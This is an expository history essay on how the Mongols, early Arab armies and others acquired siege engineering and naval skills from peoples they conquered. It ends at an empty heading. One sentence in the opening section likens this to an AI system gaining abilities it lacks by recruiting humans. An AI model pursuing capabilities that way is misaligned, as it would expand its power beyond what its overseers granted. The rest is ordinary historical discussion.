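# How Conquerors Acquired Siege Engineering and Other Expertise from the Peoples They Fought

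## City walls and the means of taking them

Siege engineering is the set of skills armies use to take fortified places, including building engines, mining under walls, damming rivers and raising earthworks. Several peoples who conquered large empires began their wars with little of it. The Mongols under Chinggis Khan, for example, were mounted archers from the steppe. These conquerors got much of the expertise they lacked from outsiders, often from the peoples they were fighting. They captured engineers and gunners, forced them into service, persuaded them to change sides or paid them. Historians disagree about how much some of these conquerors owed to such people. An AI system that lacked some ability might similarly gain it by recruiting humans who have it.

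### Why a wall stops horsemen

A cavalry army can burn the fields around a city and ride away, but holding the country is harder. The historian Bret Devereaux (2021), in *Collections*, distinguishes raids, which rely on surprise and a quick exit, from sieges, which aim at lasting control. A city mattered because it was the administrative centre from which a state taxed the surrounding farms, and no conqueror could run that administration while defenders held out in a citadel.

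People who shut themselves behind walls usually expected to lose a battle in the open. So the besieger was normally the stronger side, often by a wide margin, and its main problem was getting in. Speed and good archery, the great strengths of steppe armies, did little to solve that problem.

Besieging armies also had to find food. An army on the move finds fresh supplies each day, but one camped outside a city soon strips the land around it, and the defenders may already have carried the harvest inside. Horses made this worse. Rossabi (1994) writes in *All the Khan's Horses* that each Mongol cavalryman had three or four horses, and İlker Gürer puts the number on campaign at five. At those rates, 10,000 riders would arrive with 30,000 to 50,000 animals, all grazing the same ground. Rossabi also notes that Mongol horses could survive on little fodder, which would have let an army stay longer,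 though not indefinitely. Some sieges lasted for years. The Mongol siege of Xiangyang, a city of the Song state in southern China, lasted five, according to a University of Washington teaching page.

Besiegers also needed large numbers of men who would dig ditches and build ramps under orders. Devereaux points out that aristocrats who ride to battle rarely want to do such work. The Assyrians, Macedonians and Romans used professional or semi-professional infantry. The Mongols' own strength was in horsemen. They acquired infantry during their wars in northern China and used it mainly in sieges, according to May's *Military Integration in Mongol Warfare*.

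### Ways in

The easiest way to take a walled city was to get it to surrender. Assyrian kings, who ruled much of the Near East between 911 and 609 BC, put carvings of stormed cities on their palace walls, where visiting dignitaries would see them. A town that opened its gates early spared the attacker months of work and gave the army access to its grain market. An army needed no engineering to accept a surrender, but its threats carried little weight unless the townspeople believed it could eventually get in.

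A blockade meant closing every road until hunger forced the city to surrender. It required little technical skill, only guards, patrols, and a fortified camp to protect the besiegers from sorties and relief armies. But keeping the besieging army supplied was very hard, and the defenders could win by holding out longer than it could. Devereaux gives the difficulty of supply as the reason the most effective ancient armies seldom starved cities out.

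Ladders needed only carpenters and brave men, but they worked only against a surprised or overstretched garrison, because a soldier on a ladder can hardly protect himself. Wooden siege towers took more skill to build. Some delivered troops onto the wall, but more often they served as high platforms from which archers could clear the defenders off it. Under that cover, a crew could bring up a battering ram, a heavy beam that struck the same spot again and again. Assyrian carvings mostly show rams battering the city wall's towers, which were hollow and easier to knock down than solid wall.

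To bring down a wall, miners dug a tunnel under its foundations, starting perhaps 100 metres away, beyond easy reach of the defenders. They held up the roof with timber props as they dug, then burned the props so that the wall above collapsed. The work required people who could keep a tunnel on course, judge its depth and prevent it from collapsing early. Rock or wet ground could stop the digging.

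An earth ramp let troops climb to the top of the wall. It probably took the most labour of all these methods. Hundreds of soldiers worked day and night, starting out of bowshot and building towards the wall, while archers tried to keep defenders off the parapet. The ramp often needed an internal timber frame, which the besiegers had to protect from fire.

Besiegers could flood a city instead of relying on large numbers of diggers, but they still had to build a dam or cut a channel, and to know where the water would go. The Mongols tried flooding in 1209–1210 at Zhongxing, the capital of Western Xia in north-western China. They had plenty of labour but not enough expertise in hydraulic engineering, and they nearly drowned themselves when they diverted a river into the city. The city did come to terms. May suspects that the flood damage was only part of the reason, and that the inhabitants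 had also decided it was better to have peace with such unpredictable attackers.

The strongest besiegers used several of these methods at once, forcing a small garrison to spread itself thin. This required planning as well as technique. Devereaux adds that most engines were too big and heavy to travel with the army, which had to build them on the spot. An army therefore mainly had to bring people who knew how to build them. May, however, describes a Mongol siege train that followed slowly behind the cavalry with camels.

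### Stone-throwers

The trebuchet is a lever that throws stones. A beam pivots on an axle near the top of a frame, with a short arm on one side and a long arm on the other. A sling hangs from the tip of the long arm. One of its cords is fixed to the beam, and the other ends in a loop over a metal hook. When the short arm goes down, the long arm whips up and the sling swings round behind it. At a certain angle the loop slides off the hook, the sling opens and the stone flies out.

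In a traction trebuchet, a team pulls the short arm down with ropes. The design came from China, perhaps as early as the fourth century BC, and had reached the Mediterranean by the late sixth century AD. An experimental study, *Traction Trebuchet*, describes thirteen small machines that a group built over nine years, mostly without skilled carpenters. Each took 12 to 30 hours to build. Six people pulled the ropes and a seventh held the sling. They threw stones of 2 to 4 kg about 80 metres, taking roughly 20 seconds a shot, and corrected the range by bending the sling hook with a hammer.

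Chinese armies used far larger teams. The historian Kate Raphael gives a range of 40 to 250 pullers, depending on the machine.

A counterweight trebuchet uses a falling weight instead of pullers. An editors' note in *The Book of Ser Marco Polo* describes how the crew fires it. They wind the long arm down with a windlass, which lifts the weight on the short arm, and a catch holds the beam in place. They then lay the sling in a wooden trough and load the stone. When someone pulls the trigger, the weight drops and the beam flies up. The energy available for the throw depends on how heavy the weight is and how far it falls. *Trebuchet* (Saimre 2006) dates the earliest accounts of such machines to the mid-twelfth century, in Islamic countries, Byzantium and Mediterranean Europe.

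| Machine | Crew | Stone | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small traction, modern rebuild | 6 pullers, 1 sling holder | 2–4 kg | about 80 m | *Traction Trebuchet* |
| Chinese traction | 50 | 5 lb (2.3 kg) | 85 yards (78 m) | University of Washington |
| Largest Chinese traction | 250 | 125 lb (57 kg) | 85 yards (78 m) | University of Washington |
| Counterweight, Mongol army in China | 10 | up to 200 lb (91 kg) | not given | University of Washington |

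By these figures, the largest traction machine threw half a pound of stone per crew member, and the counterweight machine threw up to twenty pounds per crew member. In the first two rows, seven modern amateurs match a Chinese crew of fifty. The most likely explanation is that the Chinese numbers include men who took turns on the ropes.

The counterweight trebuchet was more powerful than the traction trebuchet but slower to shoot. *Traction Trebuchet* uses a Danish museum's machines for comparison, and the small counterweight trebuchet there needs about ten minutes to load and shoot. A light traction machine could shoot some thirty stones in that time. Small traction machines were therefore better suited to attacking people and flimsy structures, and heavy counterweight machines to attacking battlements and masonry.

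*Traction Trebuchet* disputes the common view that even the older type of trebuchet needed trained engineers and many expert craftsmen. It suggests that an enterprising carpenter could build one after seeing it in use. The evidence for this is good for small machines but much weaker for one with 250 people on the ropes, where the difficulty lies in getting them all to pull together. The rebuilt machines also threw stones too light to do a wall much harm. Hitting a target was harder than building the machine. When the Avars, a people from the steppe, attacked the Byzantine city of Thessalonica in the late sixth century, they had their engines ready by the third day. Most of their shots missed, according to the *Miracles of Saint Demetrius*, a collection of stories about the city's patron saint.

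Small errors mattered more with the counterweight trebuchet. Saimre, who built one and tested it at an Estonian hillfort, explains that the stone has to leave the sling at the right angle, just as the weight reaches its lowest point. If it leaves too early, some of the energy stays in the machine and shakes it, and if it leaves too late, the stone loses speed. A badly tuned machine may reach only 10% of its theoretical range, whereas the best modern ones, designed with computer simulations, reach up to 70%. Saimre also recounts that Hernán Cortés ran out of cannon ammunition while besieging the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan in 1521 and accepted an offer to build a trebuchet. The first stone went straight up, came down on the machine and wrecked it.

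### Fire, gunpowder and cannon

Besiegers and defenders both threw fire, mostly at wooden roofs, gates, siege towers and other engines. Arabic and Persian writers called the burning liquids naft. Using it safely was a skilled trade, and some armies kept special troops for it.

Gunpowder is a mixture of saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal. The saltpetre supplies oxygen, so the powder can burn without air. A mixture low in saltpetre is an incendiary, which burns fiercely and sets things alight. With more saltpetre, the powder explodes in a closed case because it burns so fast that the gas bursts the case.

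A bomb, which a trebuchet can throw, carries its powder to the target and goes off there. In a gun, the powder sits in a tube closed at one end, and the gas from the burning powder drives a ball or arrow out of the other. An army could therefore have gunpowder for a long time without having guns. When the Jurchen, founders of the Jin state in northern China, besieged the Song capital Kaifeng, they bombarded it with rocks and gunpowder bombs from more than a hundred catapults, according to the University of Washington page. Medieval texts often blur these categories, and naft later came to mean gunpowder too, which is one reason historians still dispute who carried gunpowder west.

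Cannon replaced the trebuchet slowly. Saimre dates the first cannon to the 1320s, which fits Europe, though Chinese guns are some decades older, and thinks that only the more advanced cannon of the fifteenth century clearly surpassed the trebuchet. Early guns needed dry powder and a constant source of fire, while a trebuchet worked in the rain and used timber and stone that an army could find almost anywhere. Big guns also depended on a much rarer craft, casting a heavy bronze tube without hidden flaws that could make it burst and kill its crew. They also needed powder makers, gunners, and teams of men and oxen to drag them to the wall.

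### Earth walls and stone walls

The best way to attack a city wall depended partly on what it was made of. In China and much of Central Asia, builders used earth. They poured damp soil between boards, pounded it hard, then raised the boards and poured the next layer. The finished wall was very thick and had no joints to break open. A stone that hit it tended to sink in or knock off a lump. Water and patient digging did more damage, and the wooden towers and parapets on top were easier targets than the wall. Brick facing became common in China only under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), so the Mongols mostly met bare earth there and the Manchus, four centuries later, often met brick.

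Syrian cities and castles had walls of cut stone, which could be much thinner. One surviving tower at Acre, on the coast, has walls no more than a metre thick. Masonry cracks under repeated blows, and a whole section can collapse when miners dig out the ground beneath it. Even so, historians disagree about how often stone-throwers alone breached a stone wall. In 1291 the Mamluks, who ruled Egypt and Syria, brought at least 72 trebuchets to Acre, including 14 or 15 counterweight machines. They got into the city by undermining a corner of the outer wall.

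### The conquests in order

- From the 630s, Arab armies took Syria, Egypt and Iraq from the Byzantine and Persian empires. Within a generation they also had war fleets in the Mediterranean.
- From 1209, the Mongols attacked Western Xia, then the Jin, and finally the Song, whose last resistance ended in 1279. Other Mongol armies fought their way across Central Asia into Iran, Iraq and Syria.
- In 1453, the Ottomans took Constantinople, the Byzantine capital, after bombarding its stone walls with very large cannon.
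- From the 1620s, the Manchus, who came from the lands north-east of China, fought Ming garrisons armed with European-style guns. They entered Beijing in 1644.

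## What counts as acquiring a capability, and the disputed case of the Arab sieges

An acquired capability is the power to do something that a conqueror could not do at the outset of a war, gained from outsiders during the war and used in it. For a case to count, four things have to be true:

1. The conqueror lacked the ability when the war began.
2. The ability came from outsiders whom the conqueror reached through the war, whether it captured them, forced them, won them over or paid them.
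3. The ability worked under the conqueror's own command.
4. It changed a later result, for example by bringing down a city that would otherwise have held out.

An army may seem to have acquired a skill from its enemy when some of its own people had learned it before the war, or when an ally supplied it. According to Robert Hoyland's *In God's Path* (2015), the Byzantine emperor Heraclius had only 5,000 men when he marched into Persian Iraq in the 620s, while the ruler of the Turks, who had come to help him, could field 40,000. The alliance greatly strengthened Heraclius, but the Turks answered to their own ruler and could leave when he did.

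Imitation, as when a carpenter copies an enemy's trebuchet, needs no help from outsiders. Buying a machine does not give the buyer the knowledge to make another. Hiring the maker is a borderline case, because the conqueror then commands the skill itself but may have found the maker on the ordinary market.

The hardest thing to show is usually that the ability changed a result, because this requires judging what would have happened without it. A garrison that surrendered under bombardment, for instance, may have surrendered because it was hungry.

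### Two views of the early Arab armies

The Arab armies of the 630s and 640s are a hard case because historians disagree about how much siegecraft they had, and there is little evidence of where they got it. A common view is that they had very little siegecraft. The military history website Weapons and Warfare gives the usual reasoning, which is that most Arab settlements had some fortification but few could withstand a long siege, so the early Muslims had little practice. It adds that it is hard to tell how much they used stone-throwing engines in the 630s.

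*Islamic History, part 30* (2016) notes that in the early accounts, cities often fall because someone inside decides to help the attackers. Chroniclers may have liked such stories because they gave the credit to the new faith, but an army with no other way through a strong wall would also depend on people inside. The post's claim that the chronicles hardly mention Arab siege engines before the conquests of the eighth century goes too far. The chronicler al-Tabari, in *The Conquest of Iraq, Southwestern Persia, and Egypt*, describes Arab catapults in use near the Persian capital in 637, and Hoyland describes Arab engines at several sieges in the 640s.

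The Norwegian historian Leif Petersen takes a very different position. In *Siege warfare and military organization in the successor states (400-800 AD)* (2013), he traces siege methods around the whole Mediterranean, including those of the caliphate, the state that Muhammad's successors ruled, back to the late Roman army. In a review for StrategyPage, Mike Markowitz lists rams, scaling ladders, catapults, mining and counter-mining as the methods that the Byzantines, the western kingdoms and the Muslims all inherited. Unskilled labourers did most of the heavy work, but a core of craftsmen and engineers survived, often in the service of great landowners or bishops. Petersen's catalogue covers more than 300 sieges between 408 and 813. In an appendix on the Arab invasion of Armenia in 640, he argues that Arab forces could storm cities without heavy engines.

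If Petersen is right about storming, an absence of engines is weak evidence of how dangerous an Arab army was to a walled town. The surrender of so many cities on terms is weak evidence too. Hoyland points out that the Romans had long accepted such surrenders, in which a community gave itself up and the victor promised in return to respect its lives, property and laws. Roman armies did this even when they were fully equipped with battering rams.

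Petersen's account does not settle when the Arabs learned these methods, which determines whether they count as an acquisition. Arab tribesmen had served in the Byzantine and Persian armies for some three centuries before the conquests. A contemporary described one sixth-century chief, Atfar, as "well-trained in the technology of the Byzantine military". Hoyland therefore sees many of the conquerors as insiders who wanted a share of the empires' wealth and already knew how the empires fought. If men with such training joined Muhammad's coalition before the invasions, the coalition already had their skills when the conquests began. But many Christian Arabs changed sides only after the Byzantine defeat at the river Yarmuk in 636, and if they brought the same training, that would be an acquisition. Neither group necessarily knew much about sieges, since training like Atfar's may have been in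 cavalry fighting.

Units of the elite Persian cavalry also joined the Arabs after the Persian defeat in southern Iraq in 638, on condition that they received the top rate of pay. They were clearly outsiders whom the Arabs recruited as a result of the war. However, the Arabs were already good at fighting on horseback, so these men mostly added to an existing strength.

A similar argument concerns the traction trebuchet. Donald Hill thought that the Arabs had almost certainly carried it to the West. *Byzantines, Avars and the Introduction of the Trebuchet* rejects this theory because it ignores evidence of earlier use. If the Byzantines already had the machine by the late sixth century, the Arabs could have learned it from the people they conquered, or in Byzantine service a generation before the conquests.

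### How late the accounts are

No surviving Muslim account of the conquests is older than the ninth century. The writers used earlier reports that had passed through many people, any of whom might have reworded a report or made one up. For the war in Iraq, al-Tabari (839–923) relied almost entirely on the collector Sayf ibn Umar. Sayf died between 786 and 809, about 150 to 170 years after the events.

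Sayf has a poor reputation. Khalid Yahya Blankinship's translation of al-Tabari's *The Challenge to the Empires*, an earlier volume, carries a warning that Sayf apparently exaggerated and distorted his material considerably. Gautier Juynboll, who translated the volume on Iraq, found the numbers so inflated that he suggested dividing them by a hundred, or by ten if they were below a thousand. He admitted that he had no evidence for this, but found that the stories made more sense afterwards. He also noticed, however, that Sayf's description of the siege of Tustar, in south-western Iran, matched an early twentieth-century plan of the place remarkably well.

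Historians disagree about how much of the Arabic sources to trust. Donner (1981), in *The Early Islamic Conquests*, considers the more extreme scepticism unwarranted and judges each report by how the early historians collected it and passed it on. Hoyland gives priority to texts from the seventh and eighth centuries, most of which Christians wrote. The best of these for Egypt is the chronicle of John, bishop of Nikiu, who lived through the conquest. It survives only in an Ethiopic translation of 1602, made from an Arabic version of what was probably a Coptic original, and the years from 610 to 639 are missing. Kaegi (1992), in *Byzantium and the Early Islamic Conquests*, warns against treating the Byzantine chronicles as a neutral check on the Arabic ones. Byzantine chroniclers also wrote long after the events, and they tend to blame the defeats on people other than the emperor.

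According to Hoyland, the ninth-century Muslim historians wanted to show a conquest by Arab Muslims under God's guidance, so they played down everyone else's part. Their silence about foreign engineers is therefore weak evidence that there were none. When one of them does credit a foreigner with helping, the report deserves a little more trust than usual, because it goes against the story he wanted to tell.

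### The sieges

The table follows Hoyland's narrative and leaves out the Persian capital, for which al-Tabari has a quite different story.

| Place | Date | Engines on the Arab side | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostra, Syria | 634 | none mentioned | surrender on terms |
| Homs, Syria | winter 636–637 | none mentioned | surrender for 110,000 gold coins |
| Tella, northern Mesopotamia | 639–640 | none mentioned | stormed |
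| Dvin, Armenia | October 640 | none, but ladders | stormed |
| Babylon, Egypt | September 640 – April 641 | none able to break the walls | surrender on terms |
| Caesarea, Palestine | December 640 – May 641 | 72 | walls breached |
| Shustar (Tustar), Iran | early 640s, two years | none mentioned | insiders let the Arabs in |
| Alexandria, Egypt | 641–642 | none mentioned | treaty |
| Alexandria, retaken | 646 | "various machines of war" | walls breached |
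| Arwad, island off Syria | 649–650 | yes | surrender on terms |
| Lapathos, Cyprus | 650 | catapults | surrender on terms |

No engines appear before the end of 640, and from 646 they appear every time. This is roughly what one would expect if the Arabs had acquired siege engines during the war. But the sample is small, and the pattern may partly reflect which places they attacked. The early targets were mostly inland towns that already dealt with Arab tribes and were willing to bargain. The later ones were ports and islands, where Byzantine ships could bring in food, so a blockade by land would have achieved little.

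The clearest report of a foreigner building engines for the Arabs concerns the siege in 637 of Bahurasir, the part of the Persian capital on the west bank of the Tigris. Shirazadh, a landholder from nearby Sabat, had already come to terms with the Arab commander Sa'd ibn Abi Waqqas. Sa'd asked him for catapults, and he set up twenty against the city. Presumably his craftsmen did the work. If so, he would be a Persian counterpart of the landowners in Roman lands who, according to Petersen, kept skilled men in their service.

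Shirazadh was certainly an outsider whom the Arabs reached through the war, and he worked at their commander's request. But the Arabs may not have needed him. In the same report, they are already bombarding the city with catapults and smaller machines before Sa'd asks for more, so at most Shirazadh gave them more of what they already had.

It is also unclear whether the city fell because of the engines. According to al-Tabari, the siege lasted about two months, and the people inside were eating dogs and cats. The Persian king offered to make the Tigris the border. An Arab soldier shouted back a reply in words he did not understand, and the Persians, believing that angels had spoken through him, fled across the river. The catapults were still firing when a man called out that nobody was left. Hoyland, who mentions no engines, dates the fall to 638 and describes a siege of at least six months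 that ended after a Persian general had arranged to evacuate the emperor and the treasury.

All of al-Tabari's details come from Sayf. The twenty catapults rest on one report, which Sayf had from a man who had it from his father. Juynboll's rule of thumb would reduce them to two. In another of Sayf's reports, the Arab officer Zuhra dies at Bahurasir from an arrow that went through a gap in his armour, but a few pages later he is alive and leading the vanguard. It seems quite possible that some Persian landholder did supply engines, since Sayf had little reason to invent Persian help. The number of engines and the order of events are much less certain.

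Shustar stood on an island in the river Karun, and the Arabs besieged it for two years without progress. Then a man from Qatar who lived in the city and a friend whose house was on the wall offered to let them in for a third of the spoils. The two men dug a tunnel under the wall, and the Arabs took the city.

This story has better support than the one about Shirazadh. Hoyland takes it from an anonymous Christian chronicle in Syriac, written in the same region in the seventh century. The idea that chroniclers invented helpful insiders to glorify Islam does not explain this story, because the chronicle's author had no wish to credit the new religion with the victory. The Arabic tradition is less firm even on the date. Al-Tabari follows Sayf in dating the conquest to 638, but adds that other historians put it in 637 or as late as 640.

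The two men certainly changed the result, but they sold the Arabs a way into one city, and this did not make the army any better at getting into the next. An army can win many cities like this and still have no siege engineering. The Persian nobleman Khurrazad gave the same kind of help when he showed Arab troops a secret way into Rayy, near modern Tehran, to take revenge on the family that ruled it. So did the local people who, according to al-Tabari, pointed out a place to ford the Tigris.

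John of Nikiu's account of Egypt supports the view that the Arabs had little siegecraft. Their general 'Amr ibn al-'As advanced while "paying no attention to the fortified cities", and after twelve months he had not subdued the north of the country. Water protected many towns in the Nile Delta from his horsemen, and others shut their gates.

The fortress of Babylon, now part of Cairo, had walls more than 15 metres high and 3 metres thick, with the Nile running along one side. The Arabs had no machinery that could break such walls. They chained officials, burned crops and built a low bridge across the river near the fortress. The bridge stopped ships from sailing on to Nikiu and Alexandria and let the Arabs move horses and supplies across. Heraclius died in February 641, and the struggle over his succession made a relief army unlikely. The garrison surrendered in April, when 'Amr promised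 to spare their lives.

The bridge is perhaps the campaign's best evidence of outside expertise. John also says that Egyptian officials arranged transport and had bridges built for the invaders. He may not mean this bridge, but if he does, local people working under Arab orders supplied engineering that the Arabs probably lacked, and it helped the Arabs control the river while they besieged a fortress they could not break into. How much it mattered compared with the news from Constantinople is unknown.

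Alexandria's defenders drove off a first attack with stones, but the city later surrendered by treaty. After a Byzantine fleet retook it, 'Amr returned in 646, and his army breached the walls with machines, according to Muslim sources from the ninth century or later. Hoyland does not give the origin of these machines. They could have been the abandoned siege engines that, according to Weapons and Warfare, 'Amr seized at Babylon in 641, but captured engines would still have needed people who knew how to work and repair them.

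**Tella and Dvin.** The best support for Petersen's argument about storming comes from further north. In 639–640 the general 'Iyad ibn Ghanm took Tella in a determined assault and killed its garrison of 300. He then quickly captured Dara, a frontier city with long experience of Persian attacks. In October 640 an Arab force crossed into the heart of Armenia, driving bulls ahead of it to tread down the snow. It got into Dvin using ladders, smoke and dense volleys of arrows. Petersen says 'Iyad commanded this force too, while Hoyland names Habib ibn Maslama.

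Hoyland draws on the Armenian historian known as Sebeos, who finished writing in the early 660s, and on an eighth-century chronicle, so the evidence for these assaults does not depend on the late Arabic tradition. The assaults show that the Arabs could storm a walled city, though the Armenians were not expecting an attack in winter, which gave the ladders a better chance than usual. In 643 the Arabs returned to Armenia and did worse. One division attacked two fortresses and withdrew with many losses, and another gave up its siege of Nakhchawan after hearing that a surprise attack had destroyed the first. Nothing in these accounts suggests outside expertise. Climbing a ladder under covering fire takes courage and good archers, and the Arabs probably had both from the beginning.

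Mu'awiya, the new Arab commander in Syria, brought 72 engines against Caesarea, the capital of Byzantine Palestine. They threw stones day and night for about five months until they breached the walls. Hoyland repeats the figure of 72 without comment, but it looks high. It equals the lowest figure for the Mamluks' trebuchets at Acre in 1291, and the Arabs had held most of Syria for only a few years. Perhaps most of the engines were small.

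Even far fewer engines could have decided this siege. Constantinople could easily supply the city by sea, so the Arabs had little hope of starving it out, and the 7,000 soldiers inside refused to surrender. If the Arabs had previously lacked such engines, as Hoyland's narrative suggests, Caesarea meets every condition except that no record identifies the builders. The most likely candidates are craftsmen from the conquered Syrian towns, whom Mu'awiya could have hired or conscripted, as he later did with shipyard workers. The builders could also have been Arabs who had learned the trade in Byzantine service, in which case whether the siege counts as acquiring a capability would depend on when they had joined him.

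Mu'awiya's forces almost certainly had siege engines by 649. Hoyland's account of the attack on Cyprus that year goes back to a contemporary report that survives in an eighth-century chronicle. Mu'awiya then used siege engines against the fortress on Arwad, but they failed. He returned the next spring with many more troops, and the islanders accepted terms. At Lapathos the Arabs offered peace for several days, then bombarded the town from all sides until the inhabitants saw that no help was coming and asked for their lives to be spared.

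## Taking over a state's offices and shipyards to build the first Arab fleets

Mu'awiya could bombard Lapathos only because he had ships to carry his army to Cyprus. When the Arabs invaded Syria in the 630s, they had no fleet in the Mediterranean. A war fleet needs many more kinds of worker than a siege does, including carpenters and caulkers to build the ships, crews to row and sail them, and people to find timber, bread and wages every year. No single defector could supply all that. In Egypt the Arabs instead left the Byzantine provincial administration in place and gave it new orders. Its offices, tax lists and workshops could keep running when the people in them changed.

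### The fleets of 649 to 655

The Arabs used Egyptian ships for transport before they fought at sea. During the conquest, 'Amr ibn al-'As ordered a local man, probably the head of a district, to deliver ships to his troops. Ships from Alexandria reportedly carried his army's provisions and booty when it marched into Libya in 642 or 643. Other ships took grain to Arabia through an old canal between the Nile and the Red Sea, after Egyptian labourers, probably conscripts, had dug it out again.

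Muslim historians credit Mu'awiya, then governor of Syria, with the first war fleet. They say the caliph 'Umar forbade him to fight at sea, but the next caliph, 'Uthman, allowed it on certain conditions. The story of the ban may be a later invention. Bruning (2022), in *Imperial Policies and the Organization of the War Fleet*, mentions two recent studies that connect it with propaganda under the Abbasids, the dynasty that replaced Mu'awiya's own, the Umayyads, in 750.

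The attack on Cyprus in 649 was a joint Syrian and Egyptian expedition. According to the ninth-century Syriac writer Dionysius of Tel-Mahre, Mu'awiya wrote to the general at Alexandria, who sent ships as soon as he received the letter. Two Greek inscriptions also mention an expedition against the island that year. Tenth-century Egyptian historians, however, do not list it among the campaigns of Egypt's governor, and Bruning wonders how far the commander at Alexandria was acting independently.

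A much larger expedition set out in 654–655. The governor of Egypt, 'Abd Allah ibn Sa'd, sailed from Alexandria with warships carrying, in Sebeos's words, "machines to throw fire, and machines to hurl stones". A second fleet of small, manoeuvrable ships gathered at Tripoli on the Syrian coast, while Mu'awiya marched overland towards Constantinople. The Arabs defeated the Byzantine fleet off southern Anatolia in the Battle of the Masts, and the emperor, Constans II, had to flee in secret.

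What happened next is less certain. Sebeos describes an attack on Constantinople that ended when a storm destroyed the Arab fleet, but Dionysius says the victorious fleet sailed on to Rhodes and then went home. Sebeos's is the only detailed account of the attack that survives, and historians long gave it little weight. O'Sullivan (2004) defends it, arguing that Sebeos was generally reliable, wrote soon afterwards, and has some indirect support in other Christian sources. If Sebeos is right, the Arabs lost much of their new fleet within a year or so of its greatest success.

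The popular accounts agree that these inexperienced sailors beat an emperor by boarding his ships. Weapons and Warfare describes the Byzantine ships as lying close together, perhaps roped to one another, so that the battle turned into hand-to-hand fighting. HistoryNet attributes the idea to Mu'awiya, who expected his men to win at close quarters. This is plausible, though neither account names its source. If it is true, the Arabs needed other people's skills mainly to reach the enemy, and then relied on their own.

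### What there was to inherit

Bruning argues that Egypt, like the rest of the Byzantine Empire, had no permanent imperial fleet when the Arabs arrived, although small flotillas must have existed. The ships that carried Egyptian grain to Constantinople stopped sailing when the Persians took the province in 619, and there is no evidence that they started again. But Alexandria was still a busy commercial port, so it must have had docks, and shipwrights to repair merchant ships. On this view, the Arabs took over the facilities and workers they needed to build a navy.

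Bruning names Salvatore Cosentino as a dissenter on the question of a standing fleet. *Constans II and the Byzantine navy* (Cosentino 2008) traces the dispute back to the historian J. B. Bury, who saw Constans II as the navy's creator, and names Hélène Ahrweiler among the scholars who rejected this view. Constantin Zuckerman, whose thesis Łukasz Różycki discusses, thinks the first permanent, central Byzantine navy, the Karabisianoi, emerged during the wars with the Arabs. If he is right, the Byzantines were building up their navy at about the same time as the Arabs.

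Weapons and Warfare lists Alexandria and Acre among the Byzantine naval bases of the late sixth century, but adds that the empire kept few warships because it had no serious rival at sea. The Byzantines could still assemble a fleet when they needed one, as they did to retake Alexandria in 646, though they may have requisitioned merchant ships for it. For Egypt, Bruning's view seems more likely, but the early Arab successes would be easier to explain if Alexandria had a few warships and trained crews.

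According to Weapons and Warfare, Yemenis and perhaps Omanis had been raiding Persian territory by sea since at least the fourth century, and Arab commanders often chose men from these coastal tribes to garrison ports such as Alexandria. The article is unsigned and gives no references. If it is right, the conquerors had some sailors of their own but lacked Mediterranean ports and shipyards, and people who could build war galleys there.

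The same article also says that most of the sailors in the first fleet built in Egypt were Muslims of Yemeni origin. This fits badly with the letters, accounts and receipts on papyrus that survive from Egypt's dry soil. Frederic Krueger, who edited one of these papyri, concludes that the sailors drafted for the sea raids were all native Christians. According to Bruning, the soldiers on board were all Muslim. Most of this evidence dates from around 700, so the crews of 649 could have been different, but it seems more likely that the Yemenis mostly went to sea as soldiers.

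The sources also disagree about who built the ships in Syria. *Fisheries and fishing boat building traditions in Egypt during the Islamic period* (2023) credits the rise of the arsenal at Acre to Egyptian shipbuilders recruited by Mu'awiya. According to Weapons and Warfare, Iranian and Iraqi shipwrights came from the Gulf to work at Acre, Tyre and Beirut. Both could be true, since a large yard might well employ several groups. Neither account credits Yemenis or Omanis with building the ships.

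### How an order reached a caulker

A civil war among the Muslims stopped most expansion between 656 and 661. Mu'awiya won it and ruled as caliph from Damascus until 680. Naval war became routine under him. From 667 to 676, Egypt took part in an expedition almost every year, including attacks on Rhodes, Sicily and Constantinople.

Around 669 Mu'awiya ordered more arsenals, state yards for building and equipping warships. The governor of Egypt, Maslama ibn Mukhallad, built one in 673–674 on the Nile island now called al-Rawda, opposite Fustat, the Arab capital of the province, and near the old fortress of Babylon. He may have been reacting to a Byzantine attack on the Egyptian coast a year earlier.

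Papas, the head of a district around Apollonopolis (modern Edfu) in Upper Egypt, received some of the orders for the fleet. Foss (2009), in *Egypt under Muʿāwiya Part I*, describes his archive of 107 texts, most of them in Greek. From these letters Bruning reconstructs how a demand travelled down to the district:

1. The governor in Fustat decided how many workmen and sailors, and what materials, Upper Egypt owed. He sent the figures to the duke of the Thebaid, the official in charge of that region.
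2. The duke divided the demand among his districts. Notaries in his office then wrote to each district head, or pagarch, with his share.
3. The pagarch had to find the men and goods. He could deduct the cost from the taxes his district owed.

The best evidence for the last step, from the pagarch to the individual craftsman, comes from another district in the early eighth century. According to Krueger, the governor's office there set a quota for each village. Local assessors drew up a register, which the village used to decide who would go. The government thus raised people for the fleet in much the same way as it raised money for the treasury.

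Many of the orders were very specific. In one letter a notary asks Papas for three specialised workmen for "the workshops of Babylon", probably the yard on al-Rawda. In another the duke's office asks for masts, unskilled labourers, and sailors, along with bread and wine for them. Papas also had to find acacia and cypress wood, anchor cables, vinegar and fighting equipment.

The duke ordered Papas's neighbour Platon, the pagarch of Latopolis (modern Esna), to send five caulkers to the arsenals at Babylon. Caulkers seal the gaps between a ship's planks. Platon sent five men, but three were rejected and came back. In a letter to Papas known as P.Apoll. 38 (*TM 39099* in Trismegistos, an online database of ancient documents), he explains that one of the three was a storekeeper and the other two were embroiderers. The Greek text is damaged but clear on this point.

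Platon had received threatening letters about the caulkers and could find no more caulkers in his own district, so he asked Papas to lend him some. The end of his letter is too damaged to follow, though it mentions a wage.

Platon had sent the required five caulkers, but three of them could not do the work. He may have hoped that nobody would check, or the villages may have sent him the men they could most easily spare. Someone at the yard who knew the trade noticed the problem, and that person was quite possibly an Egyptian shipwright too. The Arab governor could order caulkers without knowing anything about caulking because he had subordinates who understood it.

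The case also suggests that such workers were scarce, since a whole district apparently could not supply five caulkers. Upper Egypt is hundreds of kilometres from the sea, so its caulkers presumably worked on Nile boats. The administration was valuable because it could find the few men with the right skill in each district and bring them to one place.

The letters describe the 670s in some detail, but they contain little about how Mu'awiya and 'Abd Allah ibn Sa'd manned the fleets of 649 and 654. Papyri from those earlier decades deal almost entirely with river traffic. One possible exception is a fragment in which an official demands the quick delivery of at least 130 sails and ropes. Bruning infers that the early expeditions were limited in scale, geographically or otherwise. The lack of evidence may also be partly due to chance, since no archive like that of Papas survives from the 650s.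 The first fleets may have relied mainly on what commanders could requisition in the ports, and the Arabs may have begun to use the whole provincial administration for naval war only after 661.

### Avoiding service

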